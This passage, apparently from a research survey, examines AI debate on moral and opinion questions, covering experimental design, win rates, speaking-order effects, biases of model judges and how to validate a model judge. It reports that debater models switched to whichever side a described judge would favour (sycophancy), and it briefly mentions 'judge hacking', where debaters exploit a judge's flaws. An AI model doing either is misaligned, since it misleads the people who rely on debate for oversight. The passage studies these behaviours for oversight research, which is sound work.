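On a value question, researchers can still record each judge's prior attitude, count how many judges on each side change their minds, and measure how their confidence changes. They can also test whether judges agree more after a discussion. But accuracy, the Brier score and the agent score difference all require an answer key.

In the COVID-19 results, judges changed their answer in 26% of debates and 37% of consultancies. According to the answer key, 74 of the 117 changes in debates were corrections, compared with 79 of the 164 changes in consultancies. Without the key, the lower rate of change in debates might suggest that debate makes people less open to persuasion, and the rise in confidence after a consultancy could mean that people had understood the question better.

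Researchers also cannot assume that debate would protect good answers to value questions as it protected correct answers to these factual ones. Debaters can cite published studies against a false claim about masks, but people who disagree about fairness may accept the same facts. Carro and colleagues left subjective questions out of their experiments partly because a change of belief would not show that anyone's judgement had improved.

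## Setting up AI debates on moral and opinion questions

In 2025, a year before their experiments on factual topics, Carro and colleagues ran the most direct test of AI debate on questions with no known correct answer, using moral dilemmas and matters of opinion. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-4o, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash debated one another in every pairing, and a weaker model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, judged every debate. The researchers examined whether debaters won more often when they argued for a position they already favoured.

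### Measuring a debater's own position

The team began with 300 questions. It took 200 from MoralChoice, a set of scenarios with two possible actions; 50 from MoCa, a collection of dilemmas from cognitive science papers; and 50 from BeRDS, a set of contentious opinion questions. To find each model's position, the researchers asked it every question five times, told it to take a clear stance in at most 50 words, and recorded its most common answer. They then reworded the questions and dropped any on which at least one of the four models changed its answer, which left 145.

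They also checked how much the answers varied when they repeated the same wording. If a model gives answer $k$ in a share $p_k$ of repetitions, the entropy of its answers is

$$-\sum_k p_k \log p_k.$$

This measure is 0 if the model always gives the same answer, and 0.45 if one answer in six differs from the rest. GPT-4o averaged 0.012, which corresponds to one differing answer in six on about 4 of the 145 questions. The other models were similarly stable.

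Carro and colleagues call their method relatively weak. A model may repeat an answer because its developers trained it to give that kind of answer, so a stable answer is not necessarily a belief. The consistency check also removed more than half of the questions, probably including many of the hardest. Some of the paper's examples are barely controversial, such as whether a personal trainer should claim certifications they do not have. Almost any judge would have a firm view on that before the debate.

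Other researchers have chosen questions by how much people disagree. Sachdeva and van Nuenen (2025), in *Interaction Protocol Shapes Moral Judgment in Multi-Agent Debate*, collected 3,272 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong, and kept the 1,000 that divided commenters most. Liu, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Synthetic Socratic Debates*, used 131 relationship dilemmas whose average human blame rating was exactly neutral. But questions that divide people do not always divide models. In Sachdeva and van Nuenen's study, GPT-4.1 initially judged that the poster was not in the wrong in about 80% of the dilemmas.

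Liu, Song and colleagues gave the models personas that varied in age, country, politics and personality, then paired personas that had reached different verdicts. This guarantees that the two debaters disagree, but their positions come from the personas, so the method cannot show whether a model argues better for the position it gives without a persona.

### Choosing a side to please the judge

Before each sequential debate, Carro and colleagues let one model choose which side to defend. They also gave it a description of the judge written to suggest that the judge would disagree with the model's own position. For example, when a model had put duty above retribution, they told it that the judge was vindictive and inclined towards vigilante justice.

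When the models were given a description of the judge, they often gave up their own position and chose the side the judge seemed likely to prefer. They rarely did so without the description. The difference was significant in both debate and consultancy ($p < 0.0001$). Claude and Gemini switched more often when they had no opponent, while the two OpenAI models switched more often when they had one.

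Carro and colleagues describe this switching as sycophancy, the tendency to tell people what they want to hear. Switching was also a sensible way to follow the instructions, since the models were told to convince the judge. The experiment cannot show whether it helped, because the vindictive judge did not exist. The actual judge, Claude 3.5 Haiku, was given no persona and told to be objective.

Rahman and colleagues tested judges who did match the description, using fixed sides and factual claims about COVID-19. Model judges with human-like personas were right 78.5% of the time when the debaters knew the persona and 77.3% when they did not, so knowing the judge made little difference to accuracy when each side had an advocate. On a moral question, debaters could still appeal to the judge's existing values without making the better case. In their 2026 experiments, Carro and colleagues recorded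 judges' prior beliefs but did not share them with the debaters.

### Simultaneous and sequential formats

In both formats, each debater had three turns of about 200 words. In a simultaneous debate, each debater wrote without seeing the opponent's argument for that round. Every pair of models debated every question twice, swapping sides the second time, because one side may be easier to defend. With six pairs and 145 questions, that made 1,740 debates.

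The judge read each simultaneous debate in two versions, one with the order of the arguments reversed, because model judges can favour an answer based on where it appears in the text. Khan and colleagues found that swapping the answers labelled A and B, while keeping the arguments the same, could dramatically change a judge's accuracy. Averaging over both versions removes this position effect from the comparison between debaters.

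In a sequential debate, one model chose a side and argued for it first, and the other read that argument before replying for the other side. The models then swapped roles, and the new opener chose a side. There were 1,740 of these debates too, but the judge read each only once, because reversing the order would have put replies before the arguments they answered.

### Win rates and Elo ratings

Carro and colleagues calculated each debater's win rate, the share of verdicts in its favour, and averaged it over both ways of assigning the sides. A win rate of 50% means the two debaters are equally persuasive to this judge.

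To rank all four models together, they used Elo ratings, a system best known from chess. If two debaters have ratings $E_1$ and $E_2$, the first should win with probability

$$\frac{1}{1+10^{(E_2-E_1)/400}}.$$

In simultaneous debates, o3 had a rating of 110.7 and Claude Sonnet 4 had 12.9. The 97.8-point difference gives o3 an expected win rate of $1/(1+10^{-97.8/400})$, or about 64%. It actually won 61% of the debates between them, because a single rating per model cannot match every pairing exactly. GPT-4o was rated −35.3 and Gemini −88.3. Expected win rates depend only on the differences between ratings, so a negative rating only means that a model was below the average of these four.

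| Pairing | Win rate of the first model | Win rate implied by Elo ratings |
|---|---|---|
| o3 against Claude Sonnet 4 | 61% | 64% |
| o3 against GPT-4o | 69% | 70% |
| o3 against Gemini 2.0 Flash | 80% | 76% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 against GPT-4o | 56% | 57% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 against Gemini 2.0 Flash | 63% | 64% |
| GPT-4o against Gemini 2.0 Flash | 56% | 58% |

These numbers do not measure how open-minded the judge was. If a judge always picks the same answer to a question, two debaters who swap sides will each win once, so both will have a 50% win rate and look evenly matched.

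### Speaking order

In sequential debates, the second speaker won significantly more than half the time in five of the six pairings. With 290 debates per pairing, an unbiased judge would pick the second speaker about 145 times, and a count below 128 or above 162 would be unusual. Carro and colleagues attribute the advantage to the second speaker having an extra chance to attack and the last word.

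Their design allows another explanation. The opener chose which side to argue, and often chose the side that would please the fictional judge, against its own position. The second speaker then had to defend the opener's original position. If the real judge shared the debaters' usual views, it would often have already favored the second speaker's side. Randomly assigning sides to the first and second speakers would separate the two explanations.

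Some independent evidence suggests that model judges favour the last speaker. *An Empirical Analysis on Large Language Models in Debate Evaluation* (2024) reports that GPT-3.5 favoured whichever side concluded the debate. Human judges, however, may favour the first speaker. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) had 369 people each read an AI debate about who had committed the crime in a detective story. Participants were right 63% of the time when the debater accusing the real culprit spoke first, and 41% when that debater spoke second.

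The experiment used only four stories, and the speaking order was fixed within each one. The speaker accusing the real culprit went first in two stories and second in the other two. People may have preferred the first speaker, or the two mysteries in which the correct accuser went first may have been easier to solve. To tell which, the researchers would have to stage each debate in both orders.

Speaking order can also change the arguments themselves because, as *When Order Matters* (2026) points out, later speakers in a sequential debate respond to what earlier ones wrote. Sachdeva and van Nuenen measured this effect in models that discussed dilemmas and tried to agree, with no separate judge. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.1 gave their first verdicts independently, they agreed on 66% of dilemmas. When Claude went first and GPT-4.1 could see its verdict, they agreed immediately on nearly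 90%, but when GPT-4.1 went first, they agreed on only 40%.

GPT-4.1 seemed the model least open to persuasion in the simultaneous format, where it revised its first verdict in at most 3.1% of dilemmas. In the sequential format, each earlier verdict in the same round multiplied GPT-4.1's odds of giving the same verdict by about 9. A researcher who used only one format would have misjudged how easily the model changes its verdict.

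The effect of speaking order may fade over a longer exchange. In *Revealing Political Bias in LLMs through Structured Multi-Agent Debate* (2025), three models playing a Republican, a Democrat and a neutral participant debated abortion, climate change and gun violence in all six possible orders. All three expressed more right-leaning attitudes early on if the Republican spoke first, and more left-leaning ones if the Democrat did. By the closing remarks, their attitudes were about the same regardless of who had spoken first. This result is about the participants' own attitudes, so the opening could still influence a judge.

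### Why debaters won more often with their own position

The judge found all four models more convincing, as measured by Elo ratings, when they argued for their own position than when they argued against it. Carro and colleagues conclude that this supports the truth advantage assumption, since by their definition a debater defending a side it does not believe in is in effect lying.

This reasoning depends on treating a model's consistent answer as a belief. It also depends on treating arguing for an assigned side as lying, although lawyers and student debaters who do this are not usually lying. Even if models do argue better for what they believe, the judge will be drawn towards their beliefs, which helps only if those beliefs are right.

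Another problem is that the judge may have agreed with the debaters from the start. Across repeated trials of a question, it chose its more common answer 77.7% of the time in consultancy (8 verdicts per question), 85.9% in sequential debate (12 verdicts) and 84.5% in simultaneous debate (24 verdicts). With those numbers of verdicts, coin tosses would have produced about 64%, 61% and 58%.

In consultancy, each model argued for both answers, so four of the eight consultants on a question argued for each side. A judge that always believed the consultant would have split its verdicts evenly. To reach the consultancy figure of 77.7%, this judge must have rejected at least 55% of the consultants who argued for the answer it chose less often, even though it heard no opposing argument.

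Carro and colleagues themselves take the consistency as a sign that the judge's prior beliefs played a substantial role. If those beliefs resembled the debaters', they could explain the advantage of arguing for one's own position. Suppose the judge picks its preferred answer 85% of the time, whoever argues for it, and a debater's own position matches the judge's on 80% of questions. The debater's win rate with its own position is

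$$0.8 \times 0.85 + 0.2 \times 0.15 = 0.71,$$

and with the opposite position it is 0.29. This gap appears even though the debater argues equally well for both sides. The assumption of 80% agreement is invented, but a high figure is plausible because developers train models on similar text, and the same company made the judge and one of the debaters.

The judge may also have been consistent because one side had the better case. If the question is whether to lie about one's certifications, a fair judge should give the same answer every time. Repeated verdicts are therefore not enough to tell whether the judge was following a good reason or a prior belief.

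The researchers also asked a different model, GPT-5-chat, to compare arguments that the same debater had written for and against its own position. GPT-5-chat rated the arguments against the debater's position as clearer, more relevant and better supported by evidence. This makes a simple truth advantage harder to defend, since one would expect the opposite if models win with their own position because they argue better for it.

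Carro and colleagues suggest that lying takes more effort and so produces more elaborate arguments, although they doubt this pattern in people carries over to AI systems. A debater may also need more evidence to defend a less popular answer. In either case, an argument could look better on its own and still lose before a judge who disagrees with its conclusion. GPT-5-chat evaluated single arguments outside their debates, so its evaluations don't measure how well the arguments answered an opponent.

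### Separating the debater's skill from the judge's leaning

The simplest control is to ask the judge each question many times before any debate and subtract those results from its verdicts after debates. If the judge favours a higher minimum wage in 80% of trials without a debate and 84% after debates, only the 4-point increase can be attributed to the debates. This works poorly when the judge gives the same answer every time without a debate, because debates can then only weaken its preference.

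Researchers can also choose judges who lean in opposite directions. If debaters win more often when arguing for their own position on a higher minimum wage, both before judges who support it and before judges who oppose it, the advantage cannot come entirely from judges sharing the debaters' views. This test is easier to run with human judges, because it may be hard to find models that disagree. A model judge given the persona of an opponent can argue like one, but its verdicts may still follow its usual views.

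*Bias in the Mirror* (Rennard, Xypolopoulos and Vazirgiannis, 2025) used the same model in all three roles, with two copies arguing opposite views to persuade a neutral third. This setup works well for testing how firmly a model holds a political leaning, but poorly for testing the truth advantage, because the judge and the debaters have the same leaning by design.

A third control varies the debater's position while keeping the judge, question and side the same. This requires more than two debaters. If there are only two and both favour a higher minimum wage, whichever one argues for it is defending its own position and may also have the side the judge prefers. If they disagree, either both argue for their own positions or, after swapping sides, both argue against them.

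A third debater makes the comparison possible. Suppose model A favours the increase and model B opposes it. Each argues for the increase against model C, and the judge sides with A in 75% of debates and with B in 70%. The judge's leaning affects both results equally, so it cannot explain the 5-point gap. A may be the better debater, but researchers can correct for that by adding questions where A opposes a proposal and B favours it. Carro and colleagues' simultaneous debates could already provide such comparisons on questions where the four models disagreed.

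Indirect evidence from other models is consistent with the idea that judges keep their initial views. In *Arbiters of Ambivalence*, Radharapu, Revel and colleagues (2025) staged three-round debates on divisive questions, including moral dilemmas and political controversies, and allowed the judge to declare a tie. Each judge model declared ties about equally often whichever models debated. Radharapu and colleagues infer that judges maintain their stance regardless of the debaters. However, a judge could change which side it favours and still declare the same number of ties.

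### Choices for a new experiment

For debates on topics such as the minimum wage or a moral dilemma, researchers should choose questions that divide both people and the participating models. They should record each debater's position before assigning it a side, because human debaters tend to start believing in their assigned side even before they speak. They should then assign sides at random. Letting debaters choose is useful for studying sycophancy, but their choice could then explain any later result.

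A simultaneous format is the better default because the judge can read the same arguments in both orders. Carro and colleagues adopted it in 2026 because they had earlier found that the second speaker had an advantage. They also required each debater to follow a consistent line of reasoning, fearing that models trained to be truthful would end up arguing for the same position in different words. This seems at least as likely to happen on moral questions, where both debaters can agree that "it depends". Researchers who want to study replies within a round need to run every sequential debate in both orders, with each debater keeping the same side.

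Limits on length and style also matter. In the detective experiment, the researchers rewrote one side's speeches to add length, jargon, logical fallacies or an anchor (a first impression meant to influence later judgements). Together, these rewrites moved verdicts towards that side by 8.6 percentage points (95% interval 2.9 to 14.2), though the researchers had selected rewrites that worked on at least one model judge.

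Debaters' estimates of who is winning cannot replace a judge. In *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win*, Prasad and Nguyen (2025) asked ten models to privately estimate their chances of winning during 60 debates on policy motions. The average estimate rose from 73% after the opening speeches to 83% at the end, and in 61.7% of debates both sides finished at 75% or higher. When models debated copies of themselves and were told that their chance was exactly 50%, their average estimate still rose to 57%.

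A debate's verdict can be hard to interpret even when researchers record judges' opinions before and after the debate. In *This House Debates AI* (2026), a language model won 51.2% of the time in Oxford-style debates against experienced human debaters. Raters' opinions tended to move towards the side they had named as the winner, whether a person or the model had argued for it. The raters may have named that side because it persuaded them, or they may have changed their opinion to match their verdict.

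Adding questions is usually more informative than collecting more verdicts on the same ones. Carro and colleagues collected 3,480 verdicts from simultaneous debates, but these covered only 145 questions and came from a single judge, whose verdicts on the same question mostly agreed. If those verdicts reflect an unusual view of duty or promises, asking the same judge again will not reveal this, but using a second judge might.

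## Using language models as judges of value-laden debates

A model can judge thousands of debates in the time it takes to recruit a few dozen people. For their 2026 paper, Carro and colleagues collected 507 decisions from people and more than 75,000 from models. Researchers can use an answer key to check whether a model is a good enough judge of factual questions, but for value questions they first have to decide whose verdict the model is supposed to predict.

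A model that stands in for a typical reader has to match the verdicts of a broad sample of readers. If it stands in for a particular group, such as opponents of a higher minimum wage, it has to match that group even where the group differs from everyone else. If it replaces an expert, researchers need experts' verdicts and the rules those experts follow. Suttle and Lillis point out in *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (2026) that a debate judge assesses the competing arguments, whereas a court has to decide the legal question itself.

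### Model judges on contested facts

Rahman and colleagues gave GPT-4o the age, gender, education, politics and COVID-19 beliefs of people from their human experiment, then had it judge the same claims. They also tested models without a persona.

| Judge | Accuracy after debate |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o with a persona that the debaters knew | 78.5% |
| GPT-4o with a persona that the debaters did not know | 77.3% |
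| Qwen2.5-7B without a persona | 70.7% |
| People | 70.1% |
| GPT-4o without a persona | 69.8% |

The personas made GPT-4o more accurate, but no more like the people it was imitating. With a persona, it gave the same verdict as the corresponding person in 66.1% of debates, compared with 67.9% without one. Much of this agreement is inevitable, because people and models both usually pick the correct answer. If a person is right 70.1% of the time, a model is right 78.5% of the time, and their mistakes are unrelated, they will agree in

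$$0.701 \times 0.785 + 0.299 \times 0.215 \approx 61\%$$

of debates. The same calculation gives 58% for the model without a persona. So the persona judge agreed with people about 5 points more often than this baseline, and the plain judge about 10 points more often. On a factual claim the extra accuracy is welcome. On a value question, a persona is useful only if it makes the model's verdicts more like those of the people it represents.

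Carro and colleagues tested judges on their little-known scientific topics without giving them any persona or belief.

| Judge | Before debate | After debate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9% | 90.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 79.0% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |

The gain for GPT-5.2 and the loss for Gemma, a small open model, are statistically significant. The fall for Claude narrowly misses significance ($p = 0.068$), and the other changes could easily be due to chance. Carro and colleagues suggest that the facts were probably in the models' training data. Unlike the judges in the reading experiments, the models often had the answer already, so the debate added less, and a good argument for the false statement could still mislead them.

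### Instructed beliefs

In another set of experiments, Carro and colleagues told model judges to hold either the correct or the mistaken general belief about each topic. Debate moved Claude Sonnet 4 further toward whichever belief it had been given. With the mistaken belief, it chose the correct specific statement 13.1% of the time before the debate and 8.1% after. With the correct belief, its accuracy rose from 91.4% to 93.4%. With the mistaken belief, GPT-5.2 also became less accurate, falling from 16.7% to 5.6%, but Gemini 2.5 Pro improved from 3.5% to 20.2%.

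The judges' initial answers looked realistic, since people with a mistaken general belief also tended to pick the wrong specific statement. But a person who thinks supersonic airliners never existed usually lacks some information that a debate can supply. A model told to believe this still has the information, since it usually answers correctly without the instruction. Whether it changes its verdict may depend mostly on how it interprets its role. The judges were instructed to answer authentically from the assigned perspective but also to revise that perspective if the debate gave strong enough reasons, and Carro and colleagues acknowledge that these two instructions may conflict.

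A debate also gives the judge new arguments for keeping the belief it was assigned to role-play. Claude's results with a single consultant, who might argue against that belief, fit this explanation. Accuracy fell from 92% to 75% among judges assigned the correct belief and rose from 11% to 21% among those assigned the mistaken one.

The same problem could affect a model told to act as a committed opponent of a higher minimum wage. If it votes against the increase after every debate, it may be following its instructions, even though real opponents might have shifted their views after reading the same debates.

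### Panels of models

Carro and colleagues tested whether several models judge better than one by forming panels of three or seven, in which either the correct or the mistaken belief had a majority of one. In three-member panels of Claude Sonnet 4 judges only, voting after the debate gave 53.8% accuracy and confidence-weighted voting gave 55.3%. Neither was a significant improvement over the panel's answers before the debate. When the judges had to discuss the question and reach a consensus, the discussion lowered accuracy from 49.0% to 44.0%.

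Conformity explains much of this result. Without a consensus requirement, judges in the minority changed their answer during discussion 25.1% of the time, compared with 8.2% for those in the majority. With the requirement, the figures were 53.8% and 5.1%. Among judges in the minority, those with the correct answer abandoned it more often (25.8%) than those with a wrong answer switched to the correct one (17.7%), even though the correct judges reported higher confidence.

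In seven-member panels drawn from five models, discussion raised accuracy from 58.3% to 64.3%, while in panels of seven Claude judges accuracy fell from 50.9% to 48.1%. The mixed panels also had varied demographic personas, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of mixing models from the effect of the personas. Increasing a panel from three judges to seven had no reliable effect on final accuracy.

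Extra judges add little when they make the same mistakes. If the errors of $n$ judges have an average correlation of $\rho$, averaging their scores reduces random error only as much as

$$\frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

independent judges would. With a correlation of 0.5, seven judges are worth 1.75. Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, likewise report that sampling one model repeatedly adds little when its errors are correlated. Using different models does not guarantee independence either. According to *DS@GT ARC at Touché* (2026), leading models often agree strongly about the quality of debate replies, partly because some belong to the same model family, and their consensus was not a reliable guide to the official scores.

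On a moral question, researchers can measure how often judges in the minority switch to the majority's side, but they cannot tell whether switching improved the verdict. They should therefore collect independent votes before any discussion and publish how those votes split.

### Predicting which arguments change people's minds

In *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?*, Chen, Chen and Li (2026) tested models as stand-ins for ordinary readers. They used ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion, invite others to challenge it, and mark the replies that changed their view. They formed 3,016 pairs of replies to the same post, one successful and one not. They then had eight models read each reply separately, in the role of the person who wrote the post, and judge whether it would change their view.

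The models correctly identified which replies had changed readers' minds about 54% to 59% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. They agreed with one another considerably more than with the readers, so a panel of such models could be nearly unanimous and still predict readers poorly.

The researchers also sorted the posts into claims of fact (28%), value (45%) and policy (27%). The models did about equally badly on all three, so moral disagreement alone does not explain the low agreement. The results differed more by type of argument. Replies that relied only on emotional appeals succeeded with people 42% of the time but with models 24% of the time, although only 1% of replies were of this type. Models gave more weight than people did to appeals to expertise or personal experience, and favoured replies that stayed close to the original post's wording, while people favoured replies that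 added something new. *Make an Offer They Can't Refuse* (2025) similarly reports that 25 human evaluators valued emotional resonance, while model judges preferred structured logic.

Part of the disagreement may come from the data. A reply without a mark may have gone unread, or may have changed the poster's mind only after further discussion. The study also didn't compare the models with human readers predicting the same outcomes, and readers who didn't know the poster might not have done much better.

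*Ψ-Bench* (2026) reaches a more favourable conclusion. It reports that a model tended to give higher scores to replies that had changed users' views in online debates than to replies that had not. A model can do well on this measure even if it outputs "yes, this would change my mind" far too often, which would worsen its result in the yes-or-no test. The two studies also used different models and instructions.

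Instructions strongly affect a model's verdicts. When Chen, Chen and Li asked eight models to predict the poster's reaction as outside observers instead of playing the poster, all eight became harder to persuade. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite gave the same verdict under both instructions for only 41% of replies.

### Whose political arguments models accept

A language model's agreement with the average reader can hide a political leaning. In *User Attributes and Political Ideology Shape LLM Receptiveness in Online Political Debates*, Elbouanani, Taleb and colleagues (2026) showed Qwen and Llama models 5,376 debates from Debate.org. When the models read both sides in their original order, they preferred the left-wing participant in 61% of eligible comparisons and the right-wing participant in 33%. The human voters' choices were much more even across the political spectrum, and the models preferred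 the voters' winner only 56.9% of the time.

Left-wing participants may have chosen easier positions or argued better, so the researchers also generated debaters whose politics and position they could control. By the final turn, the models accepted arguments for progressive positions 68% of the time and arguments for conservative positions 27% of the time. The debater's politics still made a difference when the position was the same, with left-wing debaters winning acceptance for conservative positions in 37% of conversations and radical-right debaters in 11%.

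This does not show that the models penalised the speaker's identity, because the left-wing and right-wing debaters gave different reasons for the same conclusion, and the models may have found one kind of reason more convincing. For example, a left-wing debater might oppose a tax increase because it burdens workers, and a right-wing debater because it gives the state too much power. Favouring one kind of reason would still be a political leaning in a judge, since value-laden debates are often about how much weight to give concerns such as workers' incomes or limited government.

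The judge's political leaning was easy to change with further training. The researchers trained copies of Qwen3-8B on political articles from either Wikipedia or Grokipedia, xAI's online encyclopedia. After controlling for other differences, the Wikipedia version accepted left-wing debaters' arguments 13.1 percentage points more often than right-wing debaters' arguments, while the Grokipedia version accepted left-wing arguments 1.2 points less often than right-wing ones. A judge that has passed a test of political balance may therefore fail it after an update.

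### Scoring debate speeches

Models come closer to people when rating the quality of speeches. *Debatable Intelligence* (Sternlicht, Gera and colleagues, 2025) used 631 opening speeches on topics such as genetic engineering, 152 of them by expert human debaters and the rest by older automatic systems. Fifteen people had rated each speech from 1 to 5. The researchers replaced one rater at a time with each of 23 models and checked whether agreement with the remaining raters fell. Agreement did not fall for some models, and it rose for Qwen-72B.

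The strongest models ranked speeches in a similar order to people but gave lower scores, especially to weak speeches. Qwen-72B gave human speeches an average of about 4, as people did, but gave speeches written by GPT-2 about 1.5, almost two points below people's average rating of the same speeches. A researcher who needs only a ranking could ignore this difference, but it would affect a count of speeches above a fixed score.

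The five best model judges all preferred new speeches written by GPT-4.1 to those by expert debaters. No people rated the new speeches, so the preference could reflect either quality or style. The GPT-4.1 speeches had tidy paragraphs and an explicit structure, while the human ones were transcripts of recordings.

There is less evidence on how well models match expert adjudicators. In *DebateBench*, Tiwari, Seth and colleagues (2025) gave three models transcripts of 32 tournament debates and the official judging manual, then compared the models' scores with the adjudicators'. The models came within 5 points for about 70% of speeches. Giving every speech the average official score would have come within 5 points about 94% of the time, if the scores follow a bell curve, because the official scores varied so little (a standard deviation of 2.69 points). The models tested (o1, GPT-4o and Claude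 3.5 Haiku) are now old, so the study is more useful for learning how to interpret such agreement figures than for judging what current models can do.

Rating an opening speech is also easier than judging a debate, because nobody replies to the speech. Judges who agree on a speech's qualities may still disagree on the winner. In *JudgeProfile* (2026), which compared chatbot answers to everyday requests, the majority of people and the majority of models agreed about individual attributes in 54 of 55 comparisons, but chose the same overall winner in only 13 of 22. They noticed the same features but weighed them differently. Two judges of a minimum wage debate could likewise agree that one side had better statistics and the other a stronger appeal to fairness, yet vote for opposite sides.

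### Judges that imitate a group

*LLM-as-a-Demographic* (Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini, 2026) tested whether telling a model whose view to take makes its verdicts match different groups more evenly. It had 23 open models rate texts for politeness, intimacy and offensiveness. When the models weren't told whose view to take, they best matched White and college-educated raters. Telling them a rater's race, gender, age or education moved their ratings closer to those of majority groups and further from those of minority groups, particularly on offensiveness.

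The study compared the full spread of ratings because averages can mislead. For example, four men and four women rated how offensive a comment about abortion laws was, and the two groups' averages were the same. The men all chose ratings near the middle of the scale, while two of the women found the comment not offensive at all and one found it very offensive. A model that matched the average could have missed the disagreement among the women.

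Simulated opinion surveys give similarly poor results. *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (2026) reports that simulated citizens missed real groups' opinions by 29 percentage points on average. When one real group favoured a position more than another did, the simulated groups differed in the same direction in 49 of 110 comparisons and in the opposite direction in 51. Other work, such as *How Well Do Large Language Models Capture Human Personality?* (2026), describes a flattening effect, in which simulated answers are very similar across groups that differ in real life.

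Two alternatives look more promising. Researchers can ask a model to estimate what share of a group would side with each debater, which *From Fallback to Frontline* (2026) argues is easier than role-playing the group's individual members. They can also show the model a person's past judgements so that it can imitate that person. *PERSONAJUDGE* (2026) reports modest success with this, though accuracy varied widely between people. People who had clear preferences and usually agreed with others were the easiest to imitate, so the method works least well for dissenters.

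### Length, own-model preference and leaning

Researchers can detect the best-known biases by changing one feature of a debate and keeping the rest the same.

| Bias | Test | Sign of the bias |
|---|---|---|
| Length | Pad one side's argument without adding a new point | More verdicts for the padded side |
| Own-model preference | Have several models judge the same debates | A debater wins more often before its own model |
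| Political leaning | Give both sides arguments that mixed human panels rate as equally strong | One side keeps winning |

Yang and colleagues found across four datasets that stronger judge models were less biased towards longer answers but still favoured them. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) tested 12 biases and found strong models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, highly susceptible to several.

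A language model judge meant to imitate readers should show some preference for longer arguments, because longer replies on ChangeMyView were more likely to persuade people as well as models. The same preference is a fault in a judge meant to represent a careful adjudicator.

When a model judges debates it took part in, its preference for its own writing is hard to separate from its skill as a debater. Suppose model A beats model B in 60% of debates when A is the judge and in 50% when B is. The 10-point gap suggests that at least one of them favours its own arguments, but only a third judge or a human panel can show which. Removing the debaters' names does not remove the bias, since models can recognise their own text. According to *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026), later research links the preference to how familiar the text is to the judge, so arguments from a similar model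 may benefit too.

Control texts provide a quick check on how judge models score political leaning. In *PoliticsBench* (2026), where positive scores mean left, three judge models gave a left-leaning text an average of 50, a right-leaning text −62, and a text meant to be balanced 15.5. That last score could reflect where the judges place the political centre or a slight left slant in the text. The judges agreed closely, so comparing their scores would not have revealed an offset they all shared.

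### Validating a model judge

Suppose a team wants a model to predict how American adults would judge debates on the minimum wage. It takes 100 debates at random from those the model will judge, and has one supporter and one opponent of an increase read each. That gives 200 human verdicts to compare with the model's. (A real study would use several people from each group per debate, to learn how much they disagree among themselves.)

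| Readers | Both favour the increase | Both oppose it | Only the model favours it | Only the person favours it | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supporters | 72 | 7 | 3 | 18 | 79% |
| Opponents | 48 | 23 | 27 | 2 | 71% |
| All | 120 | 30 | 30 | 20 | 75% |

Agreement of 75% sounds good, but a model that always voted for the increase would agree with people 70% of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. If $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ the agreement expected by chance, then

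$$\kappa = \frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}.$$

Overall, people favour the increase in 70% of verdicts and the model does in 75%, so chance agreement is $0.70 \times 0.75 + 0.30 \times 0.25 = 0.60$, and

$$\kappa = \frac{0.75-0.60}{1-0.60} \approx 0.38.$$

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. With 200 independent verdicts, the 95% confidence interval would run from roughly 0.2 to 0.5. In the ChangeMyView study, kappa was between 0.08 and 0.18.

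The separate results for supporters and opponents are more informative than the total. Kappa is 0.30 for supporters and 0.42 for opponents, even though the model agrees with supporters more often. Supporters nearly always vote the same way, so chance agreement with them is high, which lowers kappa. When the model and an opponent disagree, the model almost always favours the increase, so it is a poor substitute for opponents despite the higher kappa.

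To interpret a kappa of 0.38, the team also needs to know how well two people from the same group agree. If their kappa is 0.40, the model predicts a reader's judgment about as well as another reader would. If it is 0.80, the model misses much of what readers' judgments have in common.

The team runs each debate in both speaking orders to detect the order bias that affects many model judges. It also has the two debaters swap sides and argue again.

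| What keeps winning | Likely explanations |
|---|---|
| Whichever argument comes first, or last | Position bias |
| The same side, whichever model argues for it | The judge's leaning, or a better case |
| The same debater, whichever side it takes | Greater skill, or the judge's preference for its style |

If the judge is supposed to weigh arguments, the team should also measure how much the arguments change its verdicts. To test this, Suttle and Lillis varied the quality of the advocates in 15 appeal cases that had divided real judges. The verdict should depend on both the arguments and the merits of the case, so it should neither stay the same whatever the advocates write nor always favor the better advocate. No formula determines how much the arguments should matter between these extremes, but the team could compare the judge with human adjudicators who read the same arguments.

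The team should choose the judge model and its instructions using one set of debates and report agreement on another. It also has to repeat the test when the judge or the debaters change. This matters most if developers train debaters to win the judge's approval, because the debaters may learn to exploit the judge's flaws, which is known as judge hacking.

### What agreement with people establishes

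If a model passes these tests, researchers can use it to estimate how the same groups would vote on similar debates. They could then try hundreds of formats or instructions on the model and use human judges only for the final experiment.

A model's verdicts can closely match readers' verdicts and still be wrong. If readers overlook the workers who might lose their jobs, a model that predicts their verdicts perfectly will reproduce their mistake. The verdicts can also match for different reasons. Readers may prefer one side for its argument about poverty, while the model's verdict depends on that side's clear structure. The model and the readers will then disagree when a debater writes a well-structured argument that ignores poverty.

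Disagreement between model and human judges is just as hard to interpret. In the COVID-19 debates, the persona judges and the people they imitated reached different verdicts about a third of the time, and the published accuracy figures imply that the model was right in roughly six of every ten of these cases. The researchers could count this as an improvement over the human judges because they had an answer key. No such key exists for whether a minimum wage is fair, so the same data would not show whether the model or a panel of readers had judged better.

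## Measuring success when no answer is known to be right

Researchers can score a debate on the minimum wage in many ways without knowing the right answer. None of these scores shows that the verdict was right, but several can show that something went wrong, so a bad score is usually more informative than a good one. For example, if a judge changes their verdict after reading the same speeches in a different order, something other than the arguments affected at least one of the verdicts.

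### Win rate

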